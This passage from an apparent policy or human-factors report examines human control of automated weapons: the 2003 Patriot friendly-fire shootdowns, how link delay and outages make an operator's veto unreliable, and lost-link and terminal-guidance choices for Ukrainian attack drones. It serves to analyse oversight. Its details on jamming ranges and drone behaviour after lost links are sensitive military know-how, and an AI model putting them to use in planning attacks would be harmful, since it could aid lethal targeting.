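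Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The nuclear operators were licensed professionals working in crews, so unlike students in a laboratory, they had knowledge to fall back on and colleagues who might notice what they missed. But which part of the system failed probably matters more. If a drone's engine loses power while its autopilot works normally, the autopilot gives the operator time to think about the engine, and more automation may well help. If the target-recognition software is wrong, the operator has to doubt the software they have been relying on. Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear study mostly tested something closer to the engine failure. Even so, problems with automation often arise this way, when it runs as designed in a plant or an aircraft that is no longer in the expected state.

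So the laboratory average shouldn't be used to predict how a trained drone crew will perform, and the nuclear result is no evidence that such a crew will catch a wrong target label. Newer work with AI has a similar gap, because the volunteers in the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues had a drone operator's time pressure but not the training. The Patriot shootdowns are more direct evidence about trained military crews making lethal decisions with fallible software, but they are only two cases and weren't experiments.

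### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot crews

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew do a similar job to a drone supervisor's, although Patriot is not an unmanned vehicle. They sit in a control station, see the target as a track on a radar display and share the decision to fire with software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

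John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the Army. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where the sky is more crowded and identification mistakes are more likely. The Army's first guidance was not to use automatic mode.

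In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in every step of a Patriot engagement. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about what happens to people who supervise automation, but by his account it had no effect. Hawley (2007) adds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of tests had shown the software misclassifying what the radar detected. The developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it.

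On 22 March 2003 a Tornado jet was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification equipment, which had failed, and fired in self-defence.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft, a long time compared with a 40-second attack run. But the newly trained crew had very little to check the classification against. FlightGlobal reports that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from other units rather than without people. More time might not have helped the crew much without another source of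 information.

The American and British inquiries differed in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the US finding that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed and that the crew followed existing procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence summary lists more causes, including the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the battery's isolation. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the criteria were too wide and the rules not robust enough. These findings are compatible. If the crew followed the procedures, then the procedures allowed them to kill two allied airmen because their aircraft had been misclassified as an anti-radiation missile and had not returned an identification signal.

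After this, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, in effect requiring someone to consent to firing by making them ready. Then a missile track appeared, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

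The director either didn't know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. They were still paying attention to the display and did act, but on a wrong idea of what the batteries would do next. When the machine makes the decisions, supervisors lose the knowledge they need to predict what it will do.

In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. But in 2017 he wrote that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the Patriot missile's seeker had then found the F/A-18 nearby. If the later account is right, nobody could have recognised the aircraft by studying the track, because the track came from interference. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders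 had taught them to do.

Patriot fired on 11 occasions in that campaign, nine times at enemy missiles and twice at friendly aircraft:

mistaken share = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

The Defense Science Board (2005) compared the nine missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot's two mistakes amounted to one in about 20,000 flights, but real missiles were so rare that these mistakes made up almost a fifth of all engagements. For mistakes to make up only 1% of engagements, Patriot could have made no more than one in about 450,000 flights. Rates per flight are rough, because a radar may detect the same aircraft many times or never. Still, a crew should have been much more suspicious of a missile warning than the software's overall record would justify.

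The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley cites a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." An Army board criticised the training for drilling routines instead of judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

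Hawley had reason to see the shootdowns as proof of his 1992 warning. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also faulted the training, but both found other causes as well. The Board's first complaint was that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That describes the vigilance problem well, but it only loosely fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They saw the track and worked through the procedure, and excessive trust and a lack of independent information explain more of what they did.

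*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. One of its other cases is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker, which the Navy at first blamed on the crew. Later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley would largely agree, since he traces the Patriot crews' errors to choices designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. An inquiry that stops at "the operator failed to notice" is likely to recommend more vigilance, the remedy Bainbridge gave the best reasons to doubt.

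The Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, people still left the job before they became very good at it, and crews in tests still made the same kinds of mistakes when events did not follow the script.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, went further during the war. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that authorisation. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, and luckily there were no more missiles for it to stop.

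## How delay and lost signal limit what an operator can do

The Patriot crews misread displays that were up to date. A drone operator may have to judge a target from a picture that is already seconds old, then send a command that takes more time to arrive or never does. Even a well-trained and suspicious operator can then correct a mistake only if both the picture and the command arrive in time.

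A link can suffer from high latency, low bandwidth or outages. Latency is the time data take to get through, and it may be steady or vary from moment to moment. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry each second. During an outage, nothing gets through. Video may arrive late but sharp and smooth, or quickly but too coarse to tell a bus from a truck. A designer choosing how to control a vehicle over a link therefore needs to know which of these problems it has.

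### A steady delay

With a steady delay the video looks normal. The operator sees a smooth picture of where the vehicle was a moment ago and steers a vehicle that has already moved on. In the experiments in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), data took about 300 milliseconds to travel from a small test vehicle to the operator over a real wireless network, and commands took about 100 milliseconds to travel back. That makes a total delay of 0.4 seconds. For a vehicle moving at 25 metres a second, or 90 km/h:

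distance = speed × total delay = 25 × 0.4 = 10 metres

By the time a steering command takes effect, the vehicle is 10 metres beyond where the operator saw it, and the operator's reaction time adds to that distance.

Delay also makes operators over-correct. An operator turns the wheel left, sees no change and turns it further. Then both turns show up on the screen, the vehicle swings too far, and the operator steers back after the same delay.

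Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with delays of 0 to 500 milliseconds between the joystick and the robot. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Both effects first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways that usually go with harder mental work. At those delays, the drivers may have been working harder to keep their performance steady.

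The harm from delay depends on how fast the vehicle is going, so the 400-millisecond maximum that Chen and colleagues suggest for designers is too simple as a general limit. *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, by Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, cites a simulated driving task at 55 miles an hour in which a delay of 170 milliseconds made people drive significantly worse. At that speed, a vehicle travels about 4 metres during the delay.

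People drive differently when the delay lasts several seconds. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Li and colleagues, 2024), operators drove a simulated NASA rover over craters and rocks. The last column is their average speed multiplied by the delay.

| Delay | Average speed | Distance covered during the delay |
|---|---|---|
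| None | 3.24 km/h | 0 m |
| 4 seconds | 2.56 km/h | 2.8 m |
| 6 seconds | 2.03 km/h | 3.4 m |
| 8 seconds | 1.76 km/h | 3.9 m |

The drivers slowed down as the delay grew, but the rover still went further before they saw the result of a command.

With a 4-second delay, the operators braked 3,873 times, compared with 453 times without one. Five of the eight began driving in short bursts, stopping to let the picture catch up. Their caution seems to have worked, since they hit rocks 959 times with the delay and 861 times without it, which was not a significant difference. But it took more time and effort, and their average workload rose from 54 to 68 on a 100-point scale.

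The 6- and 8-second results come from a later study and don't continue the first study's trend. Average workload at 6 seconds was 37, well below the first study's figure for 4 seconds. But the later operators had about three hours of practice for each delay instead of 30 minutes in all, and their software had a speed limiter and a circle on the map that helped them predict the rover's path. Training and better tools may have offset much of the effect of the longer delay.

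With a 6-second delay, operators still reported a lot of over-correction at any speed above 3.6 km/h. With an 8-second delay, one operator steered too far in a crater field and got the rover stuck on a crater rim. The operator freed it with a burst of throttle while a simulated astronaut stood 4 or 5 metres in front of it. Litaker and colleagues record that the operator considered this risky, since 8 seconds is far too long to wait to correct a lurch towards someone so close.

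A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait, as a rover can, or hover, as a quadcopter can while its battery lasts. Its operator usually copes with delay through supervisory control, setting goals instead of steering. In a simulated test with 37 people, *Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots* (2020) compared direct steering with choosing points for a robot to drive to. Delay worsened direct steering, but it had no significant effect on task performance, workload or ease of use when people chose points.

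Setting a drone's goal by clicking on a picture works best when the goal stays still. If an operator clicks on a car moving at 15 metres a second in a picture that is 0.4 seconds old, the car has already moved 6 metres. Software on the drone then has to work out which object the operator meant.

Prediction is another remedy. Zheng and colleagues had 19 people drive a simulated military truck while software estimated the truck's present position and heading from delayed data. For each quantity, the software used this rule:

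rate of change of the estimate = last rate received + λ × (last value received − the estimate made for that same moment)

The software extends the latest trend and uses its past error to correct the result, with λ setting the strength of the correction. With this help, drivers finished the track faster, kept closer to the centre line and used less steering effort. Adding a simple model of how the truck steers improved the results further.

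The simulator could draw an exact view from any predicted position, which no real link can offer because a real camera has not yet been there. An operator can use prediction to estimate roughly where the drone is now, but the predicted view can't show anything that arrived after the last picture, such as a bus.

### A delay that keeps changing

Variation in latency, called jitter, may make the video freeze, jump forward and then run smoothly again. The same stick movement seems to take effect immediately one time and late the next. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) cites research linking sudden rises in latency to unstable steering, late braking and disoriented operators.

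Researchers have usually expected varying delay to be worse than steady delay, because people can learn to steer a fixed distance ahead but can't adapt to a distance that keeps changing. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds and found no statistically significant difference. They tested 19 drivers on one track, so they could have missed a modest effect, and their result is weak evidence about a jammed link, where the delay may jump from a fraction of a second to several seconds. It is still a reason not to assume that variation is always the main problem, since a long average delay may cause most of the harm.

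A designer can make a varying delay steady by holding back each image until the slowest ones would normally have arrived. Steering then feels consistent, but the operator sees older images. That is reasonable when the operator is following a road, but bad when they are waiting to call off an attack and want the newest image, even if images arrive unevenly.

Goal-setting copes with jitter for the same reason that it copes with a steady delay. Jitter can make an abort command fail, because the command has to arrive by a deadline. If commands usually take 0.4 seconds but one in twenty takes 2 seconds, the average delay is 0.48 seconds. A vehicle moving at 25 metres a second travels 12 metres in that time, but 50 metres during a 2-second delay. Anyone checking whether an operator can stop a vehicle should use the longer delay.

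### Too little bandwidth

On a link with little bandwidth, the operator gets fewer pictures, coarser ones or a narrower view. Commands are affected much less because they are small. At 9,600 bits a second, a 100-byte command takes less than a tenth of a second to send, while a 60-kilobyte photograph takes 50 seconds. An abort command can get through easily, but the picture showing the need for it may arrive too late. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the operator still has causal power over the system but loses epistemic access to its situation.

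An operator can choose a destination from a photograph even when photographs arrive every 50 seconds, which is far too infrequent to steer by. Witus, Ellis and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving*, tested this method, which they call "point-and-go", on rough ground with degraded communications. Shawn Hunt, who worked on that study, fully describes an experiment with the same design in his dissertation.

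In *Robotic Goal-Based Semi-Autonomous Algorithms Improve Remote Operator Performance*, Hunt (2010) had six students drive a PackBot, a small tracked robot armies use for bomb disposal, to five targets along a 45-foot course. The floor was flat or had small or large wooden bumps. Hunt corrupted some of the data sent in both directions, at four levels ranging from no dropouts to dropouts of three-quarters of a second. The screen held the last good picture until another arrived. The students either steered with a game controller or clicked on a point in the picture and let the robot drive there. They completed 288 runs.

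Steering was faster, taking an average of 22.89 seconds to reach a target, against 30.05 for the best version of point-and-go. But the students rated that version the easiest, at 4.03 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 10, and they found steering especially hard on rough ground with long dropouts. Hunt concludes that operators preferred point-and-go. The difference in times is a good reason to keep manual steering available, since an operator under fire may accept harder work to save 7 seconds.

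The versions of point-and-go also differed in how much they depended on the link, and automation meant for a bad link should depend on it as little as possible. Two versions kept the chosen point in view by tracking it through the video as it arrived at the operator's computer, so blur and compression hindered the software as well as the operator. Hunt tried to move the tracking onto the robot, but a hardware fault prevented it. The best version calculated the distance and direction from the operator's click and then measured the robot's own movement, so it didn't need to track anything in the video.

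The sample was small, and the six students were in a laboratory where they could hear the robot's motors, which a distant operator could not. Hunt also found that bumps affected driving times more than dropouts did. The experiment is fair evidence that people can steer through dropouts shorter than a second, but it can't show how they would cope with dropouts of 10 seconds.

In trials with a simulated robot arm, *TEAR* (2026) found that higher latency mainly made tasks take longer. Losing a moderate share of data packets had little effect on success, but severe packet loss made the arm fail more often because it was acting on old or incomplete commands. *TEAR* therefore argues for keeping software on the robot that can continue the task on its own.

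### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, limited the bandwidth between robots and their operators at the 2015 finals of its Robotics Challenge. Robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, get past debris and climb stairs, as they might after a nuclear accident. A two-way channel of 9,600 bits a second stayed open. During the indoor tasks, a much faster channel from the robot to its operators worked only in short bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

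IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* describes how the company supplied equipment to imitate a damaged network. One entrant, Team THOR, practised with the same equipment in a garage. This practice matters because operators who have trained only on a perfect link have never had to decide how long to wait for a picture.

Teams commonly automated balance, foot placement and arm movement. Operators found the valve or drill in the robot's three-dimensional scan, marked its position and approved the robot's plan before it moved. A 30-second gap then slowed the team but was usually harmless, since a robot standing on both feet could wait.

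Boston Engineering (2022) found that successful approaches to operating the robots let operators concentrate on task strategy instead of small movements. The top teams differed markedly, so operators' effort was a poor guide to how autonomous a robot was. The best teams did not simply automate the most. A clear display and a well-practised procedure can save an operator as much work as another automatic function.

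Several teams still traced falls or lost time to operators who had skipped a step or sent the wrong instruction. Even a robot with good balance would carry out a wrong instruction sent over a low-bandwidth link. Approving whole plans reduces the number of commands a link must carry, but each mistaken approval then sets off a longer series of movements.

### One operator, four aircraft and a poor network

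When several vehicles pass messages to one another, delays add up. *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010) describes a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones that searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The drones flew themselves. The operator identified each target, approved task lists and had to approve every weapon launch.

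Southern ran 3,780 missions of 10 minutes each, with delays of 0 to 10 seconds on every link and three network arrangements. In the best arrangement, every drone could reach every other drone and the ground station directly. In the worst, messages could travel only one way around a ring, so with a 10-second delay on each link, a drone's report could take 40 seconds to reach the ground station.

Any delay reduced the area covered and the targets found during searches by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, and longer delays did no further harm. Tracking was more sensitive, and a 10-second delay reduced it by about 4% in the better networks and by 15% in the ring. Attacks suffered most because each one required a drone to find the target, the operator to identify it and approve a plan containing the attack, another drone to keep track of the target, and the operator to approve the launch. Averaged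 over the networks, a 10-second delay reduced the share of hostile targets destroyed by about 15 percentage points.

Cutting 8 of the 20 one-way links made no significant difference as long as every drone could still reach the ground station directly. A designer with limited bandwidth could therefore protect the links to the operator first. Southern also tried prompting the operator to review the plan more often, but found no evidence that this compensated for a poor network.

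Southern ran these missions with a model in place of a live operator. The model was built from an earlier experiment with 30 people, and its results matched theirs when the network was perfect. It is unknown whether they would match on a bad network, because real operators might slow down, stop trusting the map or start approving plans without reading them. The model also approved every launch and never misidentified a target, so the thesis measures how much work gets done under delay, not how many bad attacks an operator would catch.

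Drones can search without waiting for a person, so delay has little effect on the search. A step that needs a person's approval has to wait for the network every time. A commander who is judged on targets destroyed therefore has a strong reason to remove the approval, and the figures would then improve even if the drones attacked the wrong things.

### No signal at all

In an outage, the operator sees a blank screen or a frozen picture. A frozen picture is more dangerous if nothing marks it as old, because the operator may keep making decisions from it. The operator can no longer steer, choose points or approve plans. The vehicle can only follow instructions it already has, including whatever its designers preset for a lost link.

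Intermittent contact is enough for some jobs. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, held from 2018 to 2021, teams sent robots into mines, a power station and caverns to find objects such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors. Rock and concrete blocked the radio signals. Robots dropped small relays behind them to extend the network, explored alone beyond its reach and came back into range to send their findings. Each team had a single supervisor, who directed the robots when they were in contact and checked possible finds before reporting them. Teams could submit only a limited number of reports, and each false find the supervisor accepted used one up.

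The robots searched on their own when they were out of contact, and a person later decided what they had found. This suited the task because a backpack in a tunnel stays where it is, and a mistake lost points. The decision can't be delayed in this way when a drone is diving on a target.

Suppose a drone selects a target 600 metres away, flies towards it at 30 metres a second and will attack unless the operator vetoes. It will arrive in 20 seconds. The warning takes 1 second to reach the operator, who needs 10 seconds to judge it, and the veto takes 1 second to travel back:

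time to spare = 600 ÷ 30 − 1 − 10 − 1 = 8 seconds

If an outage delays the warning or the veto by more than 8 seconds, the veto arrives too late. If the drone also needs 2 seconds to turn away, the limit falls to 6 seconds. At 60 metres a second, the whole approach takes 10 seconds, which is too short for this operator to veto in time even over a perfect link.

The 10 seconds for judgement is an assumption, and people vary. In the experiment behind Southern's model, people took an average of 6.79 seconds to identify a target and 3.97 seconds to approve a launch, but some identifications took more than 20 seconds. Southern fitted a curve to the identification times. Applying that curve to the 20-second approach, and leaving out the time the drone needs to turn, gives the following estimates:

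| Outage that delays the warning or veto | Time left to judge | Judgements that would come too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 seconds | 4% |
| 4 seconds | 14 seconds | 9% |
| 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 19% |
| 12 seconds | 6 seconds | 43% |
| 16 seconds | 2 seconds | 92% |

The veto becomes unreliable well before it becomes impossible. These figures are probably too favourable, because participants in that experiment saw clear pictures with one right answer, and the software did not let them finish with a wrong answer. An operator deciding whether a blurred shape is a truck or a bus would probably need longer.

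The timing of an outage matters as much as its length. An outage may cause no delay if it starts after the operator has received the warning and a clear picture, and ends before the operator presses the key, although the operator won't see anything that changes during it. But outages are most likely near the end of an attack, because the drone is getting closer to any jammer that protects the target, and its descent puts hills and buildings between it and the operator. Lipa's Bumblebee, for example, lost its signal during the dive.

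A link that works almost all the time can therefore still fail when the operator needs it. If it works for 99% of a 20-minute flight, it is down for 12 seconds. If those are the last 12 seconds, the operator has 6 seconds to judge the target, and on Southern's curve more than 40% of vetoes would come too late.

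## Choosing what a vehicle does when its link fails

Designers and operators decide in advance how a vehicle will act during an outage. This is called its lost-link behaviour. The options range from stopping or landing on the spot, which is the most cautious, to looking for something new to attack, which is the most permissive. Each step towards the permissive end takes another decision away from the operator.

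### Detecting that the link has failed

A vehicle first has to detect that it has lost contact. Typically the control station sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the vehicle times the gap since the last one. The designer sets how long the gap must be before the lost-link behaviour starts. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres before it reacts if the limit is 2 seconds, and 600 metres if it is 30 seconds. But on a link that often drops out for 3 or 4 seconds, a 2-second limit would repeatedly interrupt the mission, and the crew would soon want to switch the behaviour off.

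This method can miss a link that fails in one direction. If only the downlink fails, the station's signal still reaches the vehicle, which carries on as if someone were watching. To prevent this, the station can confirm in each signal that it is receiving the vehicle's data, and the vehicle can treat a missing confirmation as a lost link.

The FAA's "predictable or planned maneuver" is predictable only to people who know the plan. An operator who knows that the drone will circle for four minutes and then fly home can warn other units, work out when it should appear, and recognize that something else has gone wrong if it doesn't. Without knowing the plan, an operator can't tell whether the drone is following it or has crashed.

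### Stopping, returning or waiting

Stopping takes the least control from the operator. A ground robot that halts when contact fails takes no further action without orders, and it can resume from the same place later. That suits a bomb-disposal robot in a corridor, but it is a poor choice for a robot carrying ammunition along a road under fire, because the enemy can stop it with a jammer and then shell it.

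A quadcopter that loses its link can land, but it comes down on whatever is below. If it lands in enemy territory, the crew will probably lose it, and the enemy may learn from it. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes two protections against this. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, needs a PIN code before each mission, so whoever captures the drone can't use its targeting functions. Ukrainian firms also encrypt their software to make it hard to copy. An unplanned landing may wreck a fixed-wing aircraft. In each case the operator has no video and only a last known position, so someone has to go and look for the aircraft.

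Returning is often a better default for an aircraft. It saves the vehicle and usually brings it back into radio range, so the operator may regain control well before it lands. But the drone has to know where it is, and both sides in Ukraine jam satellite positioning as well as command links. Some drones navigate by camera instead. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that a drone with its software flew three miles on a test range and returned to its starting point without satellite positioning. Fog, snow or darkness could make navigating by camera much harder.

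A drone can also navigate home correctly but arrive at the wrong place, because the boat that launched it has moved or the crew has left to escape shelling. A straight route home may cross a hill or another unit's airspace, and it may show the enemy where the crew is. An armed drone also brings its bomb back. The crew usually discovers these problems only when the drone is overdue or arrives somewhere unexpected.

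Waiting keeps the mission alive through a short outage. It takes more from the operator than returning does, because the vehicle stays in danger and uses up battery that the operator may have wanted for something else. Suppose a quadcopter has 20 minutes of battery, flies at 15 metres a second and loses its link 6 kilometres out. The flight takes 6.7 minutes each way, and the crew wants 2 minutes in reserve:

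time to wait = battery − time out − time back − reserve = 20 − 6.7 − 6.7 − 2 = 4.6 minutes

If the wind has risen since take-off and slows the return to 10 metres a second, the trip back takes 10 minutes and the drone can wait for only 1.3 minutes. A fixed waiting limit of 4 minutes would then leave it short of home, so the software should recalculate the limit during the flight.

Waiting inside a jammed area is useless if the jammer stays on. The drone could go back to the last place where it had contact and wait there. The VGI-9 can instead keep going. Its screen shows the pilot how badly interference is affecting the signal, and when jamming starts the pilot can switch on a mode the makers call cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction. The drone may then come out on the far side of the jamming with its link restored.

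The pilot has to decide before the link fails whether the drone should hold its heading and height, and can't correct its course afterwards. After 600 metres, a heading error of 5 degrees puts the drone about 50 metres off its line, and it won't climb if the ground rises. This is a reasonable risk for a cheap drone that would otherwise crash, but a bad one over a town.

### Continuing a reconnaissance route

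A reconnaissance drone can often finish its route without an operator, because its pictures can be delivered later. The robots in DARPA's tunnels worked this way. However, the operator can't choose where the drone looks next, or send it back for a second look at something odd at the edge of the picture.

Ukraine's long-range attack drones already fly much of their journey on stored instructions. According to CSIS, they must cross a band of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, and a typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, said he received a 15- to 20-page plan before each mission, with details for every minute. He said the final approach was mainly manual, against targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the link works at that distance, but the example suggests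 that a drone can fly itself through jamming and still have a person control the final attack.

A stored route can go out of date during the flight. Another unit may start using the same airspace, or the vehicles the drone was sent to photograph may leave. If the drone crashes, the crew loses every picture the drone had not yet sent. If the drone's position estimate is wrong, it may attach the wrong location to a good photograph, and nobody will notice unless someone compares the photograph with a map.

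This matters a lot when someone else will fire at the location. In a demonstration in 2024, Ukrainian forces flew a V-BAT, an American reconnaissance aircraft, 95 kilometres into contested territory. It found a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike. With no link, it would have had to carry the coordinates home. A V-BAT can stay up for 8 to 10 hours, and a mobile missile battery could be far away by the time the aircraft returned. If the battery had moved and people fired at its old position, they would hit an empty field or something worse, even though a human had approved the strike.

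### Finishing an attack the operator started

Terminal guidance is onboard steering over the last stretch to a target, often by image recognition. With the VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, finds and confirms a target in the video, and activates the lock. The software then flies the final approach. If the link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments, such as aiming at a tank's thinnest armour.

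An operator who can only make small adjustments has much less control than Janusz had when he pulled out of his test dives. A product description that mentions pilot input after the lock could mean either level of control, so a reviewer should ask whether the operator can break off the attack or only make small adjustments.

Jamming explains much of the appeal of letting a drone continue without its link. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that turned for home whenever it lost contact would turn back just short of almost any target protected this way. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, while commanding Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfered with its drones. Better coordination between friendly units might therefore save some links without any new equipment.

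Delay also makes manual attacks difficult. CSIS says operators can face delays of two to three seconds, during which a car moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 to 45 metres.

The operator can still have some control after the drone locks onto a target. CSIS gives 1 kilometre as the average range at which software recognises targets in combat. Suppose the pilot locks from that range, the drone flies at 20 metres a second and a jammer covers the last 300 metres. The approach takes 50 seconds, and the link may still work for the first 35, before the drone enters the jammed area. An operator who sees a bus arrive during that time could call off the attack, provided the drone is designed to accept commands after the lock.

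Terminal guidance can fail because the pilot chose the wrong target, because the scene changed after the lock, or because the tracking software lost the target behind smoke and locked onto something similar. It can also succeed without doing much damage. Ukrainian operators expect a hit within what they call a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably hit a tank but perhaps not where it is weakest. The operator sees none of this while the link is down. The Bumblebee's crew could see where their drone exploded only because another drone was filming.

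### What the hit rates rest on

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures helped make the case for terminal guidance, but the evidence for them comes from interviews rather than a trial. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and people from several military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. They were in a good position to know, but some of them also sell the software, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of hits would be.

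The report describes the improvement as three to four times, which matches the top of the manual range (70 ÷ 20 is 3.5 and 80 ÷ 20 is 4). The midpoints of the two ranges give a fivefold improvement (75 ÷ 15). Operators also told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time, and the improvement over the midpoint of that range is less than twofold. Software probably helps novices far more than experts, which fits another finding, that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

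The two rates may also count different things. Frontline operators said that 10 to 15% of missions succeed, which seems to include every drone that takes off. If the higher figure includes only drones that got close enough to lock a target, the comparison is unfair. For example, if 100 drones take off, 60 lock a target and 45 hit, the software's success rate is 75% of locks but only 45% of launches.

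CSIS adds that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The average number needed is

drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

which gives 8.3 at a hit rate of 12% and 1.3 at 75%. The numbers agree with one another, but they come from the same interviews, so they aren't separate evidence. A large improvement is still quite believable, given how often jamming cut the link near the target. Its exact size is unknown, and so is the number of hits that were on the right target, because the success rate doesn't record mistakes of that kind.

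Such drones were rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built. The percentage is rough because the order may have run beyond 2024 and the report elsewhere describes the 2 million as "contracted" rather than built.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that by August 2026 machine vision was in use at scale for the final stage of attacks on targets that an operator had chosen. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports an estimate by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes. That estimate covers drones of every kind, including those a person flies all the way, so it doesn't measure the use of machine vision. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield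 AI?*, published in August 2026, gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones, which attack other aircraft. Because this is a best result against aircraft, it can't confirm or update an average success rate against ground targets such as trucks and trenches.

### Ways to keep the person connected

The fibre-optic cables on most of the National Guard's drones keep the pilot in control despite jamming, but carrying the cable leaves less capacity for battery or explosives, and its length limits how far the drone can fly. The cable can also snag on a tree or snap, and it may lead the enemy back to the crew.

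A drone controlled by cable also needs a different lost-link behaviour. Radio contact may return when a drone moves, but a cut cable cannot be repaired in flight, so waiting is pointless. Unless the drone has a radio as well, it must land, return or finish its task, and the designer has to choose among these just as for a radio drone. A cable also does not help one operator supervise many drones.

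Relays pass the signal on from a point that both the drone and the operator can reach, which helps when hills or the curve of the Earth block the direct path. Ukrainian crews can turn an ordinary small quadcopter into a relay by changing its payload. Using one requires a second aircraft, with its own battery and perhaps its own pilot, and adds some delay. If four drones depend on one relay, losing it cuts off all four. CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable in battle. They also help less against a jammer next to the target, because the attacking drone still has to receive a signal there.

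Radios that resist jamming can keep a link open without a cable or a second aircraft. Quantum Systems, a drone maker with a plant in Kyiv, uses radios in its Vector reconnaissance drone that look for a clear frequency when one is jammed. The X2, an older drone from the American company Skydio, used fixed frequencies, as US military requirements from the early 2010s had allowed, and it did badly against Russian jamming. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

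When the V-BAT arrived in Ukraine in summer 2024, it relied mainly on jam-resistant radios. It later flew successfully on a test range with seven powerful jammers running, and Ukraine then ordered more than 200 from its maker, Shield AI. The company could build 120 a year at the time, so the order would take at least 20 months.

By comparison, a terminal-guidance module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs about $50 to $100. An armed force can more easily justify a good radio on an aircraft that flies for hours and comes back than on a quadcopter that explodes on its first successful mission. Partly because of this cost, cheap attack drones are the most likely to lose contact with their operators near the end of a flight.

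### Searching for a new target

With terminal guidance, the operator has at least seen the target. If the vehicle is allowed to search for a new target after losing its link, software chooses the target, and people control only the limits they set beforehand, such as the area, time and type of target. US policy on lost communications has also distinguished between these two cases.

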